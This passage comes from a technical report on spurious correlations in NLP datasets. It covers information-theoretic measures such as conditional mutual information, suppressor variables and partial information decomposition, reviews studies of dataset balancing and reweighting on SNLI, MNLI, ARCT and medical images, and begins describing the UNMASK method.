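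When reviews are less symmetrical, a part that matters can also have zero gain. Polite reviewers might write "was delicious" in 90 per cent of their positive reviews and "wasn't delicious" in 90 per cent of their negative ones. Favourable adjectives then appear in 90 per cent of reviews of either kind, so their gain is 0. Of the individual parts, only the negation has any gain, at 0.53 bits.

### Recovering the missing bit

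Conditional mutual information measures what a feature G reveals about the label Y to someone who already knows another feature F:

I(Y;G|F) = H(Y|F) − H(Y|F,G)

For the four rows above, let F be the linking phrase and G the adjective. Knowing the linking phrase leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing both parts leaves none, so the adjective has a conditional mutual information of 1 bit. The general rule is that

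I(Y;F,G) = I(Y;F) + I(Y;G|F)

When one review in ten has a negation, the adjective provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, and the negation provides the remaining 0.47 bits given the adjective.

The information gain from the food depends on what the auditor conditions on. It is zero given both the linking phrase and the adjective, because those two determine the sentiment. If the auditor conditions only on the adjective, in data where half the reviews have a negation, the gain is still the full 0.19 bits.

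An auditor who does not know which features work together has to search the combinations. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million, and about 167 billion triples. A computer can test 50 million pairs, but few datasets contain enough examples of each. Two words as rare as "nobody" would occur together in only about ten SNLI examples if they occurred independently. If neither word were linked to the label, the probability that all ten examples shared a label would be about 1 in 20,000. The Bonferroni threshold for 50 million pairs is one in a billion, so a screen could never flag that pair from those ten examples alone.

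A common way to run fewer tests is to pick the feature with the highest gain, then add whichever feature has the highest conditional mutual information given the first, and so on. This fails for exclusive or, because neither feature has a high gain on its own. If the auditor already suspects one of the two, such as negation, testing every other feature conditional on it takes only 9,999 tests. Another option is to train a model on the full text, as in the measurements of usable information. A good enough model would find the bit, but its score would not show which words provide it.

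### Features that cancel noise

A positive conditional mutual information does not prove that a feature affects the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two numerical features, which follows earlier work by Haufe and others. The label z is 1 or −1, and η is noise that has nothing to do with it:

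x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The second feature, x₂, is pure noise, so its gain is 0. But a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 computes x₁ − x₂ = z and never makes a mistake. If the noise is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, then x₁ is 0 half the time, and in those cases it gives no information about the label. By this new calculation, x₁ alone has a gain of 0.5 bits, and x₂ adds the other 0.5 when x₁ is known.

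Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no link to the label but influences a feature that has one. A confounder, by contrast, influences both the label and another feature and so creates a link between them.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can use a patient's age to better determine whether their blood pressure is unusual.

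A model can give a suppressor more weight than it gives the informative feature. In the version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, both features contain noise, with standard deviation s₁ in the informative feature, s₂ in the suppressor, and correlation c between the two. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor −c s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative feature. With a correlation of 0.8 and five times as much noise in the informative feature, the suppressor gets four times the weight, with the opposite sign.

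Length can have this role in text. Suppose a classifier counts positive words such as "nice" and "good". Reviewers use two such words per 100 out of politeness, and two more if they liked the food. Reviews are 100 or 200 words long, and length is independent of sentiment.

| Length in words | Sentiment | Positive words | Positive words minus one per 50 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | negative | 2 | 0 |
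| 100 | positive | 4 | 2 |
| 200 | negative | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | positive | 6 | 2 |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, half of all reviews have a count of 4, which leaves the label ambiguous. The count therefore has a gain of 0.5 bits and the length has none, but together they provide the full bit. The last column shows how a model can use the length to remove the polite words from the count.

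Relying on length helps if people start writing longer reviews. A rule that ignores length and labels a review positive when it has at least four positive words would misclassify every long negative review, while the corrected rule would still be right every time.

The corrected rule's reliance on length does harm when the relation between length and politeness changes. On another website, reviewers might use two polite words per review regardless of its length. The rule that ignores length would then be right every time, but the corrected rule would get every long positive review wrong. Adding 100 words of directions to the restaurant would also make the corrected rule label a short positive review as negative.

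Comparing the model's outputs for short and long reviews would not reveal this reliance, because the corrected score is 0 or 2 equally often in both groups. Haufe and colleagues note that, in their simplest example, the best model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and they question what it means to say that such a model "uses" the feature. This matters for a protected attribute such as gender, because a large weight on it may serve only to remove its influence from other features.

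Even a search of all pairs can miss a suppressor. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) combine a suppressor with exclusive or by making the label depend on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. One feature is the first signal plus some noise, another is the second signal minus the same noise, and a third is the noise itself. None of the three has any gain alone. Pairing the noise with either of the other features also gives no gain, because the pair recovers only one signal, which gives no information about whether the other has the same sign. The noise helps only a model that has all three features, so an auditor would need to search triples to find it.

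### Unique, shared and joint information

Subtracting a feature's gain from its conditional mutual information does not reliably measure how it interacts with another feature. The difference is 1 bit for the linking phrase and the adjective, which interact, and it is negative when two features repeat each other. But a feature can both interact with another and repeat it, and then the two effects cancel.

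Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example in which the target is the result of three coin tosses. Source A contains the first toss, the second toss and an encrypted version of the third. Source B contains the second toss and the encryption key. A has a gain of 2 bits, and its conditional mutual information given B is also 2 bits. The difference is therefore 0, even though both sources contain the second toss and reading the third requires both.

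Partial information decomposition separates these contributions. It divides what two features reveal about the label into four parts: information unique to F, information unique to G, information that both share, and joint information that only the combination provides. The parts must satisfy

I(Y;F) = unique to F + shared

I(Y;G) = unique to G + shared

I(Y;F,G) = unique to F + unique to G + shared + joint

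These three equations have four unknowns, so in general we have to define one part before we can solve for the others. For the toy reviews, the equations and the requirement that no part be negative are enough to determine all four. The table gives our new calculations of the parts in bits.

| Features F and G | Unique to F | Unique to G | Shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking phrase; adjective (half the reviews negated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
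| Count of positive words; length | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Food; linking phrase and adjective together | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |

Halder and colleagues propose to measure how spurious a dataset is by the unique information in its spurious features. By that measure the food scores 0, because it adds nothing for a model that understands the rest of the review. The food would still help a model that can't combine the linking phrase with the adjective, so a score of 0 does not guarantee that a model won't learn the shortcut in training.

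For the general case, Halder and colleagues use a definition by Bertschinger and others. It considers every joint distribution Q in which F has the same table with the label as in the real data, and so does G, but in which the two features may be related to each other differently:

unique to F = the lowest I(Y;F|G) under any such Q

The result is 0 exactly when someone with only G and random numbers could construct a substitute for F that is equally informative about the label.

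Other definitions give different answers. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review, counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on which is best. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares several of them on a small distribution in which, it argues, each source should have both unique and shared information. Four measures, including the one that Halder and colleagues use, find no unique information in either source. Three others count all of each source's information as unique.

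Larger sets of features are even harder to decompose, because two features give four parts, three give 18 and four give 166. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) avoids the full decomposition by averaging each feature's interactions with the remaining features. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, give each feature separate scores for its mutual information with the target, its contribution to joint information, and how much of its information is redundant.

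### Unique information and accuracy on the worst group

Halder and colleagues tested their measure on images, where the background is the spurious feature and the foreground is the one a model should use. In Waterbird, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. In Dominoes, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, and the task is to identify the vehicle. Dominoes has two versions, which differ in how strongly the digit is linked to the vehicle.

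The team separated the foreground from the background, used a neural network to sort each into a few clusters, and calculated the four parts from the cluster counts. They then fine-tuned an image classifier for the original data and three altered versions, and each time measured its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and background it handled worst. One altered version had equal numbers of every combination. The other two mixed the two types of background, either by adding the images together or by placing half of each side by side.

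| Version | Waterbird | Dominoes 1.0 | Dominoes 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 bits, 29.8% | 0.173 bits, 90.7% | 0.562 bits, 79.8% |
| Equal groups | 0.0001 bits, 86.6% | 0.0002 bits, 91.4% | 0.246 bits, 86.9% |
| Backgrounds added | 0.0001 bits, 89.9% | 0.00004 bits, 94.7% | 0.00001 bits, 85.5% |
| Backgrounds side by side | 0.00007 bits, 93.0% | 0.000006 bits, 96.5% | 0.000003 bits, 87.4% |

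Each cell gives the unique information in the background, then the worst-group accuracy. Within Waterbird and Dominoes 1.0, versions with less unique information always have higher accuracy, although the differences among the altered versions are tiny. In Dominoes 2.0, the version with equal groups has far more unique information than the one with added backgrounds, but slightly higher accuracy.

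The measure's values are not comparable across datasets. The original versions of Waterbird and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same unique information, but worst-group accuracy is 30 per cent on Waterbird and 91 per cent on Dominoes 1.0. A model's choice between two cues also depends on how easily it can learn each one, which the decomposition does not measure.

Some of the estimates also seem to be wrong. Halder and colleagues prove that unique information can't exceed a feature's own gain. Making the groups equal should reduce the digit's gain to 0, so the 0.246 bits for Dominoes 2.0 is probably an estimation error.

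Waterbird has the opposite problem. With equal groups, the four estimated parts add up to 0.035 bits. But the classifier was right at least 86.6 per cent of the time in every group, so by Fano's inequality the images must provide at least 0.43 bits about the type of bird. This new calculation suggests that the clusters lost more than nine tenths of the information, including most of the information from the birds themselves. The finding that the background is much more informative than the bird may therefore reflect the clustering as much as the dataset.

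In a later version, *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) tried several candidate measures on constructed examples and counterexamples and arrived at a new one. They report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy and similar results across six benchmark datasets. In both versions, someone must decide beforehand which features are spurious.

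### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Researchers disagree about how to make that decision. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 papers and found four ideas of what is wrong with a spurious correlation. In 44 per cent of the papers, the problem was that the correlation fails on new data; in 36 per cent, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28 per cent, that it is harmful; and in 18 per cent, that a person doing the task would not use it. Some papers relied on more than one idea.

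The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) formally defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, and a spurious correlation as an association between such an attribute and the label. But an attribute associated with the label does predict it, at least in that dataset, so "non-predictive" cannot mean a gain of 0.

Gardner and colleagues hold that every link between a single word and the label is spurious in a language-understanding task, and they use a gain of 0 as their standard. Eisenstein objects that this treats very different words alike. In "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may be linked to positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "the pizza" to "the movie" doesn't change the label, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

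The standard is also nearly impossible to meet. In the toy grammar, all three parts have a gain of 0 only if both foods are equally popular and exactly half the reviews of each sentiment contain a negation. A larger grammar would need many more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in real text will have some gain, and that finding the links that threaten a model requires knowledge of the task. For example, the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who is in the cast. An auditor can state this without a causal model of the whole language, and it implies that the link between Steven Seagal's name and sentiment in IMDb is spurious.

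Eisenstein uses the same reasoning to connect two views of spurious links, that they are not causal and that they are unreliable. Word meanings are fairly stable across kinds of text, but word and topic frequencies are not. A link that exists only because pizza is popular is therefore more likely to break than one that depends on what "delicious" means.

However, a word that affects the label can also be an unreliable cue. A classifier that reads only the adjective is right 90 per cent of the time when one review in ten has a negation, but only 50 per cent of the time when half of them do, although no word has changed its meaning. Its accuracy depends on how often negation occurs. Gardner and colleagues are concerned with exactly this kind of failure, which counterfactual invariance does not detect.

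The word "nobody" in SNLI raises the same difficulty. For the premise about a boy in a large pool, changing "Nobody is in a pool" to "A boy is in a pool" changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. Because the label is not invariant to the word, the best-known cue in the dataset is not spurious by the causal standard. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither standard can separate a negation from an adjective, even though negation was one of the cues that first drew attention to the problem. Eisenstein only sketches a possible solution, which is to look at many tasks together and prefer that each word be directly informative about only a few labels.

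SNLI also complicates the causal standard. The toy grammar assumes that the text causes the label, as when an annotator labels a review after reading it. In SNLI, the label helped cause the text, because workers knew which label they needed before they wrote the hypothesis. Eisenstein describes how to restate invariance for that case, by asking whether changing the label would change the feature, but leaves the details to later work.

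Gardner and colleagues suspect every word that is linked to a label, which is therefore more useful for choosing what to inspect than for deciding what to remove. Removing the link between "delicious" and positive reviews would not teach a model about negation unless the data also contained enough phrases such as "wasn't delicious". Ranking words by gain can also turn up ones that no one suspected, while knowledge of the task helps only with features that someone has thought to ask about.

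Eisenstein calls a nonzero gain necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. That is true of correlations, but a model can also depend on a feature that has no correlation with the label. For example, the rule that corrects for length fails on a website with different politeness habits, yet testing features one at a time would not have flagged length in the training data.

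## MNLI, SNLI and question pairs after the dependence was removed

An auditor who decides that a link between a feature and the label is spurious can balance the data by adding, dropping or reweighting examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. In a balanced version of SNLI, "nobody" would appear equally often in entailed, neutral and contradicting pairs, and its information gain would be zero. A model trained on that data might still rely on the word. Experiments on several datasets have found that whether models do so depends on the feature.

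### Mirrored examples in an argument dataset

Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) has a claim, a reason for it and two warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. The model has to pick the one warrant that supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

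In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were surprised that BERT's best run reached 77 per cent on this task, three points below the average for untrained people. They found that the word "not" helped to predict the answer. In 64 per cent of items, it appears in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant is correct 61 per cent of the time. A new calculation from these figures gives the cue an information gain of about 0.02 bits, more than three times that of "nobody" in SNLI.

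The word "not" was one cue among many. On the test set it pointed to the correct warrant only 52 per cent of the time, so it can't explain BERT's score by itself. But a BERT model given only the warrants, without the arguments, still reached 71 per cent accuracy in its best run.

Niven and Kao cancelled these cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated. When the claim is changed to say that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the warrant that was wrong becomes right. Every pair of warrants then appears twice with opposite answers, so no property of the warrants alone gives any information gain about the answer. BERT's accuracy on the mirrored test set averaged 50 per cent and never exceeded 53.

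Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, but they had trained it on data in which the cues still worked, so this result does not show what BERT would learn from balanced data. They report in a footnote that training on mirrored items raised accuracy above chance, which they attribute to cues that combine the claim with the warrant.

Mirroring can create such cues. If all the original claims were affirmative and the warrant with "not" was correct 61 per cent of the time, then that warrant is correct 39 per cent of the time in the mirrored copies, where the claims are negated. A model that checks both the claim and the warrants for negation therefore gets the same 0.02 bits that "not" alone provided before mirroring.

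Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, searched ten datasets, including the mirrored ARCT, for cues. In the mirrored ARCT they found only overlap, which means that the texts share at least one content word. They suggest that this cue survived because it was the only feature on their list that involves both texts. But on their scale of how unevenly a feature's examples divide among the labels, overlap scored about 2 × 10^(−10) per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for "not" in the original data. BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 50 per cent on the mirrored version, so the cue was of no practical use to them.

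### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Balancing "not" cannot make negation irrelevant to an argument. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that balancing therefore has different effects on different cues. They describe the relation between a feature and a label y by two probabilities, which they take from work on causation:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, among examples that have the feature and the label y.
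- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would make the label y, among examples that have neither.

In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of zero for positive sentiment. Replacing it with another director's name would leave the review positive, and adding "Spielberg" to a negative review would leave it negative.

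The word "not" has a high probability of necessity (PN) for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency (PS). Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the pair is no longer a contradiction, so the PN is high. The PS is low because adding "not" to a neutral hypothesis often leaves it neutral. For example, if a caption gives no clue whether a man is married, it neither confirms nor rules out that he is not married.

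A table of counts isn't enough to calculate either probability, so Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature with other words and then relabelling 20 examples by hand. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for added punctuation. Twenty examples are too few to show whether negation or overlap is more often necessary, but they are enough to show that both are necessary more often than punctuation.

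On this account, a feature is spurious whenever its PS is below 1. The definition is broad, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, since context can modify the effect of almost any word. But it explains how "nobody" can be spurious despite not meeting Eisenstein's causal standard for spuriousness. A model needs to use the word, because changing it often changes the label, but should not rely on it alone, because "Nobody is in a pool" is true when the pool is empty.

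### MNLI with an added "!!" and with balanced overlap

Joshi and colleagues edited the hypotheses in MNLI so that a quarter of them ended in "!!", a feature with no effect on the label. Of those hypotheses, 90 per cent had the neutral label. If the three labels are equally common overall and the remaining 10 per cent is split evenly between the other two labels, "!!" has an information gain of 0.35 bits by this report's calculation, more than 50 times that of "nobody" in SNLI. Joshi and colleagues then dropped examples until the labels were equally common among pairs with "!!" and among pairs without it, which lowers the gain to zero.

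They used lexical overlap as the feature with a high PN. In one group of pairs, more than 80 per cent of the hypothesis's words also occurred in the premise, and in another, less than 20 per cent did. They again made the labels equally common within each group.

RoBERTa was trained on one group at a time and tested on both. Whether the training examples contained "!!" made little difference to accuracy on either group. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap and label were independent in its training data.

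Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may require only the knowledge that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same thing. A low-overlap one may require the knowledge that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Equalising the labels does not give a model this second kind of knowledge.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of PN. The experimenters added "!!" themselves, so pairs with and without it are otherwise alike, while high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways. A natural feature with no effect on the label, such as a mention of baseball, might also divide the data into groups that require different knowledge. The failure to transfer also does not show that the model used overlap as a shortcut.

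The choice of test set can also change how well a model appears to perform. HANS is a set of NLI pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. After ordinary training on MNLI, RoBERTa was right on 56.2 per cent of the HANS pairs that are not entailments, but on 93.6 per cent of similar high-overlap pairs from MNLI. For BERT, the figures were 12.9 and 82.5 per cent. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on word overlap.

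### A symbol that stays readable at zero correlation

Researchers sometimes check whether balancing worked by training a probe, a simple classifier used to test whether a feature can be detected from a model's internal state. Joshi and colleagues cite Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), who found, surprisingly, that the spurious feature was easier to detect in models trained on balanced data.

The experiment used sequences of ten numbers, with each sequence labelled 0 or 1. In one task, the label is 1 if the first two numbers are the same, and the number 2 is an irrelevant cue. In the other task, the presence of a 2 reverses the label. The correlation between the 2 and the label varied across versions of the data. A small neural network was trained on each version and tested for how easily a probe could detect the 2.

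When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as the correlation fell, but when it reversed the label, it remained easy to detect even at zero correlation. This is the exclusive-or pattern from the toy reviews, in which a feature has no information gain on its own but the answer always depends on it. Detecting a balanced feature with a probe is therefore not evidence that balancing failed.

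The task also reveals a problem with the definition of spuriousness. Adding a 2 to a sequence that has none always reverses its label, so the 2 has a PS of 1 for either label. The 2 is therefore not spurious under the definition, even though a model that looked only for the 2 would be right only half the time.

On MNLI, Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a probe could detect each feature, with higher scores for easier detection. Balancing lowered the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2 but barely changed the score for overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. This fits their prediction that only an irrelevant feature becomes harder to detect. The probe still detected "!!" with 97.7 per cent accuracy after balancing, so the model's internal state still contained information about the mark.

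Erasing the "!!" feature directly from the model's internal state lowered accuracy only slightly. Erasing the overlap feature in the same way caused a large drop in accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, which are the examples that debiasing is meant to help.

### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Real datasets have thousands of skewed words, and every text contains several of them. Serrano and colleagues tried to balance all the common words at once in SNLI, MNLI, QQP and QNLI, a dataset for predicting whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They kept every example but multiplied its contribution to the training loss by a weight. They used a program to search for weights that would make the weighted shares of the labels as equal as possible for every word that occurred at least 100 times.

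The table shows the average skew, which is the gap between a label's share among texts containing a word and the share it would have if the word were unrelated to the label. The figures for word pairs come from 200 two-word phrases picked at random from each dataset. The program did not try to balance these phrases.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Word skew before | Word skew after | Word-pair skew before | Word-pair skew after |
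|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

Reweighting reduced the skew of single words in three datasets but did not eliminate it. If a word in SNLI favours one label and the other two have equal shares, a skew of 0.057 means that the favoured label has a share of 41.9 per cent instead of 33.3, and a skew of 0.040 means a share of 39.3 per cent. By a new calculation, Gardner and colleagues' z-statistic would still flag a word with a 39.3 per cent share in unweighted data once it had occurred about 1,500 times. MNLI had the least skew before reweighting, and reweighting increased it, so Serrano and colleagues trained no models on the reweighted version.

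The tests of the trained models used the roughly 50 words most strongly linked to each label, excluding very common words such as "the". A test example containing one of these words went into the "usual" set if it had the label linked to that word, and into the "unusual" set if it had a different label. Examples with several of these words could belong to both sets.

A model that does not exploit the words should be about equally accurate on the two sets. Serrano and colleagues checked this with an exact permutation test, which gives the probability that a random shuffle of the model's correct and incorrect answers would favour the usual set at least as much as the actual results do. The table shows these probabilities, or p-values, for three RoBERTa models per dataset and weighting, and for one LSTM, an older kind of network, trained from scratch.

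| Model and dataset | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 2 × 10^(−35) to 2 × 10^(−23) | 1 × 10^(−14) to 3 × 10^(−14) |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.006 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2 × 10^(−26) to 2 × 10^(−17) | 8 × 10^(−20) to 1 × 10^(−5) |
| LSTM, SNLI | 6 × 10^(−83) | 2 × 10^(−75) |
| LSTM, QNLI | 3 × 10^(−61) | 2 × 10^(−10) |
| LSTM, QQP | about 10^(−638) | about 10^(−762) |

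The SNLI and QQP models stayed biased after reweighting. The RoBERTa models for QNLI showed little evidence of bias before reweighting and none after it. Pretraining can't explain all the remaining bias, because the LSTMs were trained only on the dataset and all three were still biased. The evidence of bias in the QQP LSTM became stronger after reweighting.

These p-values do not measure how much accuracy the models lose on unusual examples, since even a small gap is highly significant on a large enough test set. The gap may also have other causes. Serrano and colleagues point out that the few SNLI examples that contain "favorite" but are not labeled neutral may be of poor quality, and a model could get those wrong without relying on the word.

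### Why reweighting fell short

Reweighting cannot add variety to a dataset. Balancing "nobody" in SNLI would mean giving two thirds of the word's total weight to the 13 examples containing it that are not contradictions. By this report's calculation, each of them would need to count, on average, 364 times as much as each of the 2,368 contradictions. A model can memorise 13 texts without learning what "nobody" means in a new one. Serrano and colleagues similarly suggest that models generalise better from the usual examples because those are more varied.

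Heavy weights also disturb other features. Suppose a pair of words occurs in 100 examples, one of which is among the 13 heavily weighted ones. If the other 99 are split evenly among the three labels and each keeps a weight of 1, the heavy example raises its label's share for that pair from about a third to 86 per cent. This new calculation illustrates how balancing single words could have doubled the skew of word pairs in SNLI. Serrano and colleagues propose that models then learned the skewed pairs and, through them, the original links between single words and labels.

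They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias. Their SNLI evidence is limited because reweighting removed only about 30 per cent of the skew. The QQP result is more persuasive because reweighting removed about 70 per cent and the models still showed strong evidence of bias. But neither experiment tested balancing the data with new text. No set of weights can balance "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions, but a writer can produce an entailment that contains it.

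### Too little balancing and too much

Even perfect balance for single words leaves cues in their combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with four training examples:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

As in the toy reviews, no single word has any information gain. A model could learn what the words mean, or it could memorise that "very good" is positive. Memorising the phrase works perfectly in training, but it gets "not very good" wrong and doesn't cover "good" alone.

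Balancing pairs of words too would require "not good" to be positive as often as it is negative, and then a model could not learn from the data what the phrase means. More generally, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, even the full text has no information gain about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing removes all the spurious cues and still leaves something to learn.

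Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a level would be desirable. People usually leave much of the context unstated, so readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. Someone may dislike a gift, but a model that has never learned the default will do worse when the person's reaction is left out of the text. They would rather have models learn how context overrides a default, and ask for more information when they are unsure.

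Several teams built datasets by filtering out examples that were easy for a model, but larger models then solved the remaining ones. On HellaSWAG, a test of choosing how a description continues, accuracy rose from 47 per cent at its release to 93 per cent. Schwartz and Stanovsky also support their case with such gains, which they attribute to models using subtler cues, but better language understanding would have raised the scores too.

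Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about excessive balancing concerns an extreme that no real project needs to reach. An auditor can balance the word "nobody" without balancing every sentence that contains it. They also say that balancing is still useful because it removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

### Where balancing helps

*Balanced COPA* provides one of the better results for balancing. COPA is a test of common sense in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) found that BERT exploited words that were more common in correct answers, and extended the dataset so that single words no longer predicted the answer. BERT still did about as well as before, which suggests that it can learn the task to some degree without these cues. RoBERTa did not appear to rely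 on the cues to begin with.

Balancing also does well against more elaborate methods. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compared them on two image datasets and two text datasets, MNLI and a set of online comments. Dropping or reweighting examples matched the best methods within the margin of error, with two exceptions. The paper concludes that simple balancing might work only when the spurious link holds in a large majority of the data. Otherwise, dropping examples to break the link discards too much data, and reweighting has a similar effect when training is short, as it is on MNLI.

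More recent work adds new text or selects examples more carefully. When Román Jaimes trained a model only on the balanced SNLI pairs, its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by 5.3 points, compared with one point when ordinary examples were mixed in, and it labelled the edited pairs no more consistently. The ordinary examples restore the spurious links only weakly. By a new calculation, only about 95 of the 29,262 used at a time contain "nobody is".

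Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, score the difficulty of each example's causally relevant and spurious features and use those scores to select training examples. They report that ordinary training on the selected examples, sometimes only 10 per cent of the data, outperforms leading debiasing methods. *UNMASK* balances groups defined by the features it discovers and raises accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

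Developers can also change the training method instead of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model predicts confidently. This lowered the trained model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85 to 45.00 per cent. Some agreement would remain even without any shortcut, because both models are often right.

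### When balancing hurts or makes no difference

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of chest X-rays, shows that balancing can have mixed results. The researchers trained disease-detection models on images from one hospital, then added images from a second. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can predict the disease from traces of the hospital in the image. In 47 of 108 cases, the extra data lowered worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy on the combination of hospital and diagnosis that the model handled worst.

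Compton and colleagues then dropped images of healthy patients until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved 45 of the 47 cases that the extra data had harmed, although only 33 of them ended up better than training on one hospital alone. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the other 61 cases. The smaller training set probably explains much of this. Worst-group accuracy fell in 16 per cent of cases when they held the amount of training data constant, compared with 27 per cent when they did not.

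They also cite a theoretical result by Puli and others that balancing can fail even when no data is lost, because the disease and the hospital may be independent overall but dependent once the image is known. For example, suppose that half the patients at each of two hospitals have a disease that causes a shadow on the X-ray, and that the scanner at hospital A puts a similar shadow on every image. The hospital is then a suppressor variable. It has zero information gain about the disease, so the data is already balanced.

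A model that treats every shadow as disease will misdiagnose every healthy patient at hospital A. Once the shadow is known, the hospital provides 0.19 bits of information about the disease, because a shadow always indicates disease at hospital B but is unrelated to it at hospital A.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, studied balance in the number of examples from each group, rather than in how each group's examples divide among the labels. They fine-tuned models on coloured digits, online comments and two sets of medical images, and varied one group's share of the training data from zero to 100 per cent. The models did equally well on some groups whether those groups made up all of the data or none of it, but did well on others only if the data included them.

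Their explanation is that a group's share of the data matters when the model represents that group differently from the others. A model that distinguishes even digits from odd represented red and green digits almost identically, and changing one colour's share had little effect on its accuracy. Its representations of digits above and below five differed more, and its accuracy on either group fell sharply as that group's share shrank. Similarly, in MNLI, a model trained on one group did well on the other for "!!" but not for overlap.

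Alloula and colleagues prove a bound that supports this for two models that build on the same fixed representation. If, for each label, the representations of the two groups differ by at most ε in total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that don't overlap), the models' accuracies on either group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. The bound is loose, since the distance of 0.17 between high and low digits would allow a gap of 34 points. However, the measured distances also correlated with how much a group's share affected the results.

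The distance can help developers decide which data to collect. For two large models pretrained on X-rays, this distance was greater between imaging procedures and views than between demographic groups. As Alloula and colleagues had predicted, balancing the data by procedure or view raised average accuracy across groups by about three percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

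## Testing whether a model uses the features that the statistics flag

Information gain describes a dataset, so it cannot show whether a particular model relies on a feature. To test this directly, researchers can make a counterfactual edit, which removes the feature from a text without changing the correct label, and compare the model's outputs for the two versions. This test concerns the model's answer, whereas Eisenstein's counterfactual invariance concerns the correct label.

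In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava combined such edits with a statistical screen in *UNMASK*. A language model proposes features, significance tests filter them, and edits show which of the remaining features a classifier uses.

### Features proposed by a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI in batches of 40, without the labels. For each batch, the model proposed up to five surface patterns and wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.

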